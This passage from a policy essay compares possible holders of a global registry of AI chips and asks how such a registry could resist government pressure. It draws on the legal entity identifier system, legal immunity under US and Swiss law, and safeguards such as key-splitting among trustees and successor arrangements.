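Manufacturers could go further and build chips that depend on the registry. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a time-limited licence from a governing authority. If the authority renewed licences only for registered chips, an unlisted chip would stop working when its licence expired, much as a domain deleted from the root fails once stored answers expire. For new chips, this would remove the main difference between a chip registry and the root zone.

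A law or an agreement would still have to bind all the manufacturers, because a company that added this feature alone would lose customers to competitors that did not. That is easier than compelling thousands of owners, but it would not affect the millions of chips already in use. Huawei could also advertise chips that no foreigner can switch off. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 over an alleged "backdoor" in the H20, and it would have more reason to object to offline licensing, which really would allow remote shutdown. The body that renewed the licences would have more power over chip owners than ICANN has ever had over domain owners, and governments would have more reason to seize control of it.

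### Six candidates and five tests

The holder of a chip registry needs sales records to start from and must protect the commercial secrets in them. When a check finds chips missing, someone must be able to act on it. Depending on the registry's purpose, rival governments may also have to trust the holder. Finally, the holder must be able to resist capture by a government or by the companies it oversees. The candidates' ratings on these criteria, given below, are rough.

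| Holder | Access to sales records | Protection of secrets | Power to act on a gap | Acceptance by rival states | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing agency | Strong for its own exporters | Strong, except against its own government | Strong | Very weak | Weak |
| Group of supplier states | Strong outside China | Fair | Strong if members agree | Weak | Fair |
| Treaty agency | Depends on members' reports | Fair | Weak | Strong | Fair |
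| Chipmakers | Very strong for their own chips | Fair | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Multistakeholder non-profit | Weak without a legal duty to report | Depends on its host country | Weak | Fair | Depends on its board and income |
| Split design | Strong if national law compels reports | Strong if each body sees only part | Strong, through national agencies | Depends on who oversees it | Fair |

### A national agency or a group of supplier states

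BIS could start a registry soonest. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis set out a plan for a BIS registry and noted that the agency would need to deal with only two or three American vendors to register new chips. At that time Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips. American arms-export rules are already a precedent for registering manufacturers and tracing what they sell. If a buyer's chips went missing, BIS could refuse that buyer's next licence.

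The Chip Security Act would strengthen the Commerce Department's oversight of exported chips, but perhaps only slightly. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and would count "periodic" audits at the buyer's site as one. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that these audits need not be random or at short notice, although the department could write stricter rules than the act requires.

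Convergence Analysis also called BIS severely underfunded and expected American allies to resist if BIS demanded reports on sales between two foreign companies. A deeper problem is that BIS answers to a president, who may have reasons not to close a gap. The Megaspeed case showed that the Commerce Department can suspect a buyer for two years without blacklisting it.

A group of supplier states would be harder for one president to steer. Haydn Belfield, who proposed the Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the most concentrated parts of the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These five friendly governments could therefore set up the registry without waiting for other countries. Confidentiality would still be a problem. For example, TSMC might not want its order book to reach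 officials in South Korea, where its competitor Samsung is based.

The main objection is that the group would decide who else may have advanced chips. Belfield expects some countries to resent this, as they resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large buyers that might object. He accepts that China could see the agreement as hostile, but argues that existing controls cut China off completely, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

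That argument was stronger when he made it in September 2024 than it is now. Since January 2026, Nvidia has been able to seek licences to sell H200s to China without Beijing having to accept any foreign AI safety standard. Beijing would compare the agreement's terms with those licences, and it could also fall back on Huawei's chips.

### A treaty agency

The best argument for a treaty agency is that China would have a vote in it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give the United States and China joint control. It would also support each country's own efforts to verify the other's activities, including by gathering intelligence, so neither would have to rely entirely on the agency.

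Al Ramiah and colleagues also favour an international body, and suggest the IAEA or Intelsat as a model. Intelsat is a poor comparison because it owned the satellites it ran, while a chip registry would have to track chips that belong to others.

Starting such an agency would probably take years. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding. Companies may also oppose inspections. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and data-centre owners also have secrets to protect.

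Belfield would reduce that risk by having inspectors look only at randomly chosen racks in the largest clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes hardware that could show that a chip is following the rules without revealing what it is computing.

A treaty agency would still have trouble acting on what it found, because national customs agencies and suppliers would control access to chips. It would also depend on members' consent to inspections, which they could withdraw when inspections were most needed, as Iran did with the IAEA.

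### The chipmakers

Manufacturers already have the serial numbers and the records of first sales, and they can stop supplying a customer the same day. Few people want them to hold the whole registry, but Nvidia plans to require foreign companies that rent out its chips to run its tracking software, which is a step in that direction.

Regulators might hesitate to rely on Nvidia because its private assurances about chip tracking reportedly conflicted with its trade group's public position. In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had assured him they could implement the act's tracking measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker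 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the account rests on Foster's word.

If he is right, Nvidia knew that tracking was practical and let its trade association suggest otherwise while Congress was considering the bill. In September Nvidia and AMD were also lobbying the White House to remove or soften the defence bill's limits on chip exports to China, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). A manufacturer that kept the registry would have to report missing chips to the officials it was lobbying, and the reports could reduce its sales.

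Competition between chipmakers is another obstacle. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips but also design their own, and they would not want Nvidia to know where they had installed the ones they designed. Nvidia would object to a registry run by Google for the same reason.

### A multistakeholder non-profit

Chip owners might report to a non-profit when they would refuse to report to a competitor or a foreign government, because a non-profit would have no chips to sell and no foreign policy. The OHGOOD proposal comes closest to this model, although it calls for an international non-profit without specifying that it be multistakeholder.

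Its main weakness is that it would depend on manufacturers for sales records and on governments to impose a legal duty to report, and any of them could stop cooperating. If it found a gap, it would have to persuade one of them to act. ICANN's customers, by contrast, came to it because they needed something from the domain name root.

OHGOOD's public entries would expose owners' purchases to their competitors. The non-profit could instead show each government only the chips on its own territory. That would protect owners much better, but the United States and China could not then use the registry to check on each other.

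### Splitting the work

A split design gives each part of the work to a body suited to it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends this design for export enforcement. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even after several resales. This role could go to BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers that exchange signals with the chips, so that no company with a stake in the result controls the servers.

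CSET favours signal checks because they would cost less than physical inspections and be easier to extend to more chips. Inspectors would follow up suspicious results. But CSET warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and expects them mainly to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. Even if the operator were separate from the manufacturers, the system would still depend on Washington, because BIS could withdraw the operator's certificate.

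### The legal entity identifier

Financial regulators already oversee a global split system for the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation in financial markets. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which of its many subsidiaries owed money to whom. In 2011 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to recommend a global system of identifiers.

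According to the *Annual Report 2025* of the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), the Board founded the organisation in June 2014 under Swiss law. GLEIF has its registered office in Basel, but most of its staff work in Frankfurt. A Swiss agency supervises it as a foundation.

A company that needs an LEI applies to one of several competing issuers, such as Bloomberg or the London Stock Exchange. The issuer checks the company's name and address against official records where it can, assigns a code and publishes the entry. The company is supposed to renew the entry every year, and the issuer then checks it again. GLEIF accredits the issuers and publishes all their entries together for free. If an issuer stops issuing LEIs, another can take over its entries, as happened in Croatia in spring 2026, when more than 2,200 codes moved from the Zagreb Stock Exchange to a newly accredited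 issuer.

Public authorities from around the world oversee GLEIF through the Regulatory Oversight Committee, whose charter (2020) lets it review and approve all of GLEIF's decisions on governance and strategy. The committee can also ask for the removal of directors for cause, and it can end GLEIF's designation as the system's operator. Members try to decide by consensus, and a member that objects can delay a decision for a short, fixed period while the chair looks for an alternative. If they have to vote, they need a geographically balanced majority. Governments therefore have the final say over GLEIF, so it is not a multistakeholder body, but no single government can give it orders through the committee.

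National and EU rules, not GLEIF, make companies register. EU law requires crypto-asset companies to obtain an LEI before they can get a licence. Since May 2025 the Bank of England has required financial institutions to include LEIs in payments through CHAPS, Britain's system for high-value transfers. Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, reports that LEIs grew fastest in India in 2025, by 49.2 percent, after the country phased in a requirement for large corporate borrowers. GLEIF keeps the record and sets technical standards with the committee, while national authorities decide when a company needs an LEI and refuse companies that lack one.

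Without that pressure, many companies stop updating their entries. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counts 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June 2026, of which only 62 percent were up to date. The renewal rate was 89.8 percent in Japan, while in China 97.8 percent of LEIs had lapsed. This difference is probably due largely to how often local rules require a current code. It is fairly strong evidence that chip owners would not keep their entries current voluntarily, especially since hiding a chip can be profitable and hiding a company's address usually is not.

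### What a chip registry could copy from the LEI

The LEI system's division of work would suit a chip registry well. Chinese owners could report to a Chinese issuer and American owners to an American one, using the same format, and each country could compel its own companies to report. Fees could also fund the registry. GLEIF earned $18.6 million from fees in 2025, about $6 for each active LEI. An annual fee of $2 on each of ten million chips would raise $20 million, and the fee would be negligible for most owners of a $40,000 chip.

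Anyone can download and republish the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) file, so a government would gain no secrets by seizing it. A chip registry would not be open in this way, and its records of owners' locations and purchases would make it worth seizing.

A chip registry's entries would also be harder to check. Issuers could fully confirm the basic details of 87.9 percent of LEIs from public sources, because most countries keep a register of companies. No country keeps a comparable register of chips. Ownership is much harder to confirm. When a company named a direct parent that had its own LEI, issuers could fully confirm the relationship in only 51.2 percent of cases and had only the company's word in another 42.6 percent, according to GLEIF. A chip registry would need ownership data to find out whether a blacklisted company was behind an unknown buyer in Singapore.

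The LEI has only partly kept rivals in one system. Russia's National Settlement Depository became an accredited issuer in 2018. The EU sanctioned the depository in June 2022, as TASS's *EU imposes sanctions on Russian National Settlement Depository* reported. Its *LOU News* notices include new rules for its LEI service in June 2024, so it had not abandoned the system, but they do not show that GLEIF still recognised it. By mid-2026, 71.4 percent of Russian LEIs had lapsed. Some of the companies that held them had presumably lost access to the markets that required the code.

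### Enforcing export rules or verifying an agreement

If the purpose is to enforce American export rules, China's acceptance hardly matters, because the registry is meant to catch chips on their way to China. Sales records and the power to act matter most, and BIS is strong on both. The best arrangement is probably close to CSET's, with BIS making the rules and refusing licences while an independent operator runs the checks. BIS would still need other governments to admit its inspectors, and in return it could offer those governments the registry entries for chips on their territory.

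That arrangement would not work for verifying an agreement between the United States and China, because Beijing would be giving an inventory of its computing power to a body that depends on an American agency. For this purpose, acceptance by both governments matters most and protecting secrets second, so a treaty agency or a jointly overseen split design is the better choice.

Even with Chinese and American issuers on the LEI model, inspectors from the other country or from a treaty agency would have to check a sample of the chips each issuer had registered. A financial issuer seldom has a reason to lie about a company's address, but either government might tell its issuer to leave out a secret data centre.

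A registry that survived those checks would be particularly useful against hidden training runs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* explains that spreading a run across many small sites is less efficient than using a single data centre, so it takes more chips. The developer would have to keep the extra chips off the registry. If many registered chips stopped reporting their locations at once, that would also be a warning.

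The first kind of registry would be hard to turn into the second. After several years of enforcement, Chinese companies and officials would see an American registry as a list of targets. But waiting for a treaty would leave still more chips unrecorded.

Governments could reduce this conflict by separating the count of chips made from the record of where they are. Supplier states could start counting chips by serial number at the factory now, while BIS keeps the records of locations and suspected smugglers. A treaty agency could later take over the factory count without receiving the American enforcement files. China would still have to open its factories' production records, and would have little reason to do so before there was an agreement to verify.

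## Could a non-state chip registry withstand government pressure?

A non-state chip registry might be a non-profit with fifty employees that records the owners and locations of ten million AI chips. Chipmakers would report their sales to it, and owners would report when they move or resell a chip. Customs agencies and manufacturers, not the non-profit, would decide what to do about chips missing from its records. A government might secretly demand the registry's data, order it to delete a sanctioned company's entries, cut its funding, force out its head, or pass a law giving its work to a government agency.

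The registry's legal form would determine what it could lawfully refuse. It could be an ordinary California non-profit, as ICANN is, or a Swiss foundation whose host government has granted it immunity. Immunity bars courts and police from acting against an organisation in situations where they could act against an ordinary company. Governments could also found the registry by treaty, but then it would not be a non-state body.

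### Immunity in American courts

A California non-profit would have no immunity. The U.S. Congress' *International Organizations Immunities Act* (1945) covers only public international organisations in which the United States takes part under a treaty or an act of Congress, and only once the president has designated them. The president can later limit the protections, or revoke the designation because of abuse "or for any other reason". Donald Trump extended the act to the Board of Peace, which he chairs, by signing the order *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (Federal Register, 2026). A later president could revoke that designation with another order.

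A qualifying organisation has the same immunity from lawsuits as a foreign government. Nobody may search its property without its consent, and its archives are inviolable, according to the act's text on GovInfo.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the protection against lawsuits in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019). The International Finance Corporation, which lends to private companies in poorer countries, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Nearby farmers and fishermen sued it over pollution. The corporation argued that the act gave it the almost complete immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. The court held that "same immunity" means the immunity foreign governments have today. American law now lets people sue those governments over commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States.

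A registry that charged fees might face lawsuits over that business. But the court noted that the act sets a fixed protection for property against searches, rather than tying it to the protection foreign governments get. The act's clause on archives is written the same way, so *Jam* probably left a registry's files as safe as before. The court also said that an organisation's charter can set a different level of immunity, so a registry's founders should write the level they want into its treaty.

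Immunity based on a treaty is harder for a president to withdraw. In April 2025 the Justice Department told a federal judge in New York that the UN's immunity treaty did not cover UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The Biden administration had argued the opposite in the same case. Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) reports that the judge still dismissed the lawsuit that September, ruling that UNRWA was part of the UN and had absolute immunity. The judge found the treaty's text unambiguous and gave little weight to the government's opinion, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*.

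This was only one trial court's ruling, and the plaintiffs could still appeal. The treaty also covers only the UN and its subsidiary organs. The United States never joined the separate convention for the UN's specialised agencies, so a chip registry set up as a specialised agency would need either its own treaty granting immunity or a president willing to designate it.

### What Switzerland offers a foundation

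A non-profit registry would not gain legal immunity just by moving to Geneva. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities and the Financial Subsidies* (2007) excludes ordinary international non-governmental organisations, but makes an exception for other international bodies that work closely with governments or intergovernmental organisations on tasks that would normally be theirs. Such a body must also play a key role in an important area of international relations and be widely recognised. A registry would therefore have to work closely with governments and win wide recognition before it could gain protection from them.

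The Permanent Mission of Switzerland's *The 46 organisations and secretariats in Switzerland* (2025) lists thirteen bodies that had agreements under this heading in July 2025, including the World Economic Forum and several medical foundations. It does not list GLEIF, the Swiss foundation that runs the LEI system. The World Anti-Doping Agency, which also has to check on people who may be cheating, has only a tax agreement for its office in Lausanne.

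The best model for a registry is probably the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Governments, companies and charities all have seats on its board. It began in 2002 as a Swiss foundation so that it could work quickly and flexibly, and it signed an agreement with Switzerland on its immunities in December 2004 (Global Fund, 2004). Other foundations have waited about two years for theirs. IFFEd, which finances education, became a Swiss foundation in 2023 and signed in December 2025, according to the Swiss government. The Fund for the Afghan People was founded in 2022 and in February 2024 received immunities that protect its assets in Switzerland (Swiss government, *Federal Council signs agreement on privileges and immunities*, 2024).

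Under the Global Fund's agreement with Switzerland, Swiss officials cannot enter the Fund's buildings without its director's consent. Its archives and data are inviolable wherever they are, and Switzerland cannot confiscate its assets. Swiss courts cannot hear most claims against it. But Switzerland may take precautions for its own security after trying to agree on them with the Fund. Either side can end the agreement with two years' notice, and the 2007 act lets the Swiss government revoke immunities that an organisation has abused.

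The agreement binds only Switzerland, so an American judge does not have to apply it to a server in Virginia. The Global Fund had to obtain immunity separately in each country, and by April 2019 it had done so in fourteen (Global Fund, 2019).

### The five demands

The table shows what each type of registry could lawfully refuse.

| Demand | California non-profit | Swiss foundation with an agreement | Treaty organisation |
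|---|---|---|---|
| Secret order for data | Only what a judge finds excessive | Swiss orders, and foreign ones if it keeps nothing abroad | Orders from states that have accepted its immunity |
| Order to strike out entries | Foreign orders, but not valid American ones | Foreign orders; it must respect Swiss law, but Swiss courts cannot force it to | A single state's order |
| Funding cut | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, though members may still owe dues |
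| Removal of its head | Anything short of a court order | A government's request, unless its statutes give governments a vote | One member's request, but not a valid vote |
| Law transferring its work | Nothing, though it could sue for compensation | Foreign laws, and Swiss seizure while the agreement lasts | A single member's law |

A secret order would probably be a subpoena like those the US Treasury served on SWIFT. SWIFT had some of its servers in the United States, and a California registry would have everything there. A Swiss or treaty registry could stay out of reach of such an order only if it also avoided American cloud companies, because the US government could serve the order on those companies instead.

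Secret orders can also outlast the law behind them. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court approved surveillance for up to a year at a time, and the government could then direct communications companies to help it target foreigners abroad (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*). The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but companies still had to hand over data until the court's last approval ran out (Michigan Public, 2026). Separately, no form of immunity prevents an intelligence agency from breaking into the database.

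A sanctions order to delete entries would partly undermine its own purpose, because the government would lose track of the chips it was worried about. The government would more likely want the registry to refuse new entries, as RIPE NCC does for sanctioned members, or to flag existing ones so that manufacturers stopped servicing the chips. A registry outside the United States could lawfully refuse such a US order, but the US government could then sanction the registry itself.

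The United States imposed sanctions on a treaty organisation, the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, on 9 October 2026. The court has 125 member states, and had angered Washington by investigating the United States and allies such as Israel. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that the sanctions cut the court off from dollars and from American banks and technology companies, which have six months to end their business with it. At the start of 2025, more than 90 percent of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies, according to an official quoted in the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that banks, insurers and technology companies elsewhere could also face sanctions for serving the court.

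The EU could respond with its blocking statute against foreign sanctions, but the statute did not stop SWIFT from suspending Iranian banks in 2018. On 3 November, *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) was still urging the European Commission to use the statute for the court. A registry would be even more exposed than the court, because Nvidia might need a licence from the US Treasury just to send the registry a sales report.

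None of the three legal forms helps much against a funding cut. The CVE list came within a day of losing its contract in April 2025. Treaty members may owe dues, but they can leave. In *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump ordered agencies to pull out of a series of organisations.

The head of a treaty registry would be the most vulnerable to removal, because member governments could vote to dismiss them, as the OPCW's members did to its head in 2002. A private board could ignore the same governments' demands, but they might then put pressure on the head personally. The United States sanctioned the ICC's prosecutor, his deputies and several judges before it sanctioned the court as a whole.

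Congress could transfer a California registry's work to an agency, as two House members proposed for the CVE programme. It could not take over a Swiss foundation, but it could order American companies to report to BIS instead, leaving the foundation with only its old records. If Switzerland turned against the foundation, the country's two years' notice would at least give the foundation time to move.

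### What safeguards would add

An annual fee of $2 per chip could fund a registry, as fees fund the LEI system, and no government could cut off that income by withholding a grant. But most of the fees would come from the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, and the US government could forbid them to pay.

An endowment would be safer than relying on fees. If the registry spent 4 percent of it each year, it would need $500 million to match the $20 million a year from fees, which a single payment of $50 per chip could raise. An endowment would protect the registry from an accident like CVE's, but not from sanctions or from a court freezing its accounts, as one froze AFRINIC's. The registry should therefore keep part of the money outside the dollar system, in more than one country.

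Keeping copies of the registry in several countries would make deletion difficult. If three custodians compared their copies every day, they would notice a missing entry within a day and could restore it. But they could not keep the registry current once reports stopped arriving, or make a customs office consult it. The copies would also need encryption to keep their host governments from reading them.

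The registry could also split the encryption key among trustees in different countries. Suppose there are five trustees and any three can open the records. A standard method hides the key as the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and gives each trustee a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three trustees can calculate the key. With only two points, every possible key remains equally likely, so a government that compelled two trustees would learn nothing about the key.

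If any *k* of *n* trustees can open the records, a government needs *k* of them to read the records and *n* − *k* + 1 to block access. When three of five trustees are required, both numbers are three. Requiring four would make it harder to read the records secretly, but any two trustees could then stop an inspection. The choice of the trustees' countries matters as much as the numbers, since trustees from three close allies of the United States would do little to reassure China.

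Encryption protects stored records better than new ones. Employees have to read each report to check it, and a government could secretly order them to copy it before they encrypt it. Owners could encrypt their own reports, but then the registry could not compare them with invoices. A government could also ask Nvidia or a cloud company for the same information. Encryption would mainly protect the records of owners in other countries.

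A narrow mandate would help the registry refuse government requests that have no legal force. If its charter let it record only chips, owners and locations, the registry could reply that it had no power to punish anyone, much as ICANN told Ukraine. A court order or statute would override that refusal. A narrow mandate would also leave the registry with less information worth seizing.

Finally, the statutes could name a successor, as ICANN's arrangements allow for the IANA functions. The successor should already have an encrypted copy of the list, the right to use the registry's name, and contracts requiring manufacturers to report to it if the registry stops working. The handover should start automatically, for example after ten days without an update, because a judge may forbid a struggling registry from moving, as happened to AFRINIC. This would protect the list if the registry failed,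 but it would not help if a government had forbidden manufacturers to deal with either body.

### If a government orders the chipmakers to stop reporting

That last possibility is the most serious threat, and none of the safeguards prevents it. The US government could start its own list and, the same day, tell Nvidia and AMD to stop reporting to the registry. It could also press TSMC to stop reporting, since TSMC relies on American tools. The registry would keep its independence, its endowment and its copies, but its list would soon be out of date. If the world's computing power doubled in a year, the list would cover at most half of it by the end of that year.

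The registry could fall back on inspecting data centres, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a workable substitute for more technical checks, but it would need to know where they were. The report favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres because the searches may fail and a developer can link many small sites for one training run. It also recommends interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which could reveal some hidden sites but would not replace factory counts.

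Defenders of an independent registry can reply that other states would not trust the American list. Those states would stop reporting to it or start their own, and Washington would know less than before. That might deter Washington, depending on what it wanted to know.

Foreign buyers' distrust would hardly deter a government that only wanted to enforce export controls. American law already reaches the five companies with most of the world's compute, as well as Nvidia's sales records. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil might distrust an American registry, but they would report to it if Washington made that a condition of getting chips. Their distrust would hurt Washington only if they could do without those chips.

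The threat is much stronger if the United States and China have agreed to limit AI training. Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI compute, but Washington would most want to count those chips and could not do so without Beijing's cooperation. Beijing could make the same threat by ordering Huawei to stop reporting, but it would then lose its information about American data centres.

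An agreement could make the consequences of interfering with the registry more certain. For example, if one side's factory reports stopped for thirty days, the other side would no longer have to observe the limit. Without such a rule, a president in a crisis might expect other governments to protest but do nothing more. Even with the rule, the threat would not deter a side that had already decided to race ahead or believed the other was cheating.

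A registry would also withstand pressure better if several states required the reports. If Taiwan's law made TSMC report how many chips it produced, an American order to Nvidia would stop Nvidia's sales reports but not TSMC's production count. The registry would then know how many chips had no reported sale, though not who had them. Taiwan might give in to American pressure, but Washington would have to persuade another government instead of instructing a company.

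### Who could correct the registry

The better these protections worked, the harder it would be to correct the registry's mistakes. Suppose it wrongly reported that a cloud company had lost 1,000 chips, and Nvidia then refused the company's next order, worth $40 million. If the registry had full immunity, the company might find no court to hear its case. The farmers in *Jam* faced this problem. The lender claimed that nobody could sue it, even though its own internal audit had criticised its supervision of the power plant.

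Swiss law partly addresses this problem by requiring the government, before it signs a headquarters agreement, to make sure that the organisation has a satisfactory way to settle private disputes. The Global Fund's agreement requires the Fund to provide one but does not say who should decide the cases. A chip registry could go further by accepting binding arbitration, with arbitrators whom it did not choose alone and who could order a correction within days. It would then be immune from seizure and secret searches, but customers could still pursue legitimate complaints against it. AFRINIC's experience suggests that the arbitrators should also be able to dismiss repeated claims quickly.

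Arbitration would not catch a registry that quietly favoured one country or ignored missing chips, because the owners who benefited would not complain. Outside auditors could test a random sample of the registry's entries and publish the error rate for each country. The registry could also publish how many government demands it received and how many it refused, as far as the law allowed.

Somebody also has to be able to dismiss a corrupt or incompetent head. The governments whose laws require the reports could do this together, much as the committee that oversees the LEI system can ask for a director's removal. The rules would have to prevent both hasty dismissal and permanent deadlock. The consensus rule in the draft treaty on superintelligence would let Beijing protect even a dishonest director-general. It would be better to require a tribunal hearing before any dismissal and a majority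 vote in which abstentions count toward the total. Those rules would have kept the OPCW's head in office. The majority would also have to include states from more than one alliance. The board could suspend the head's access to the records until the tribunal rules.
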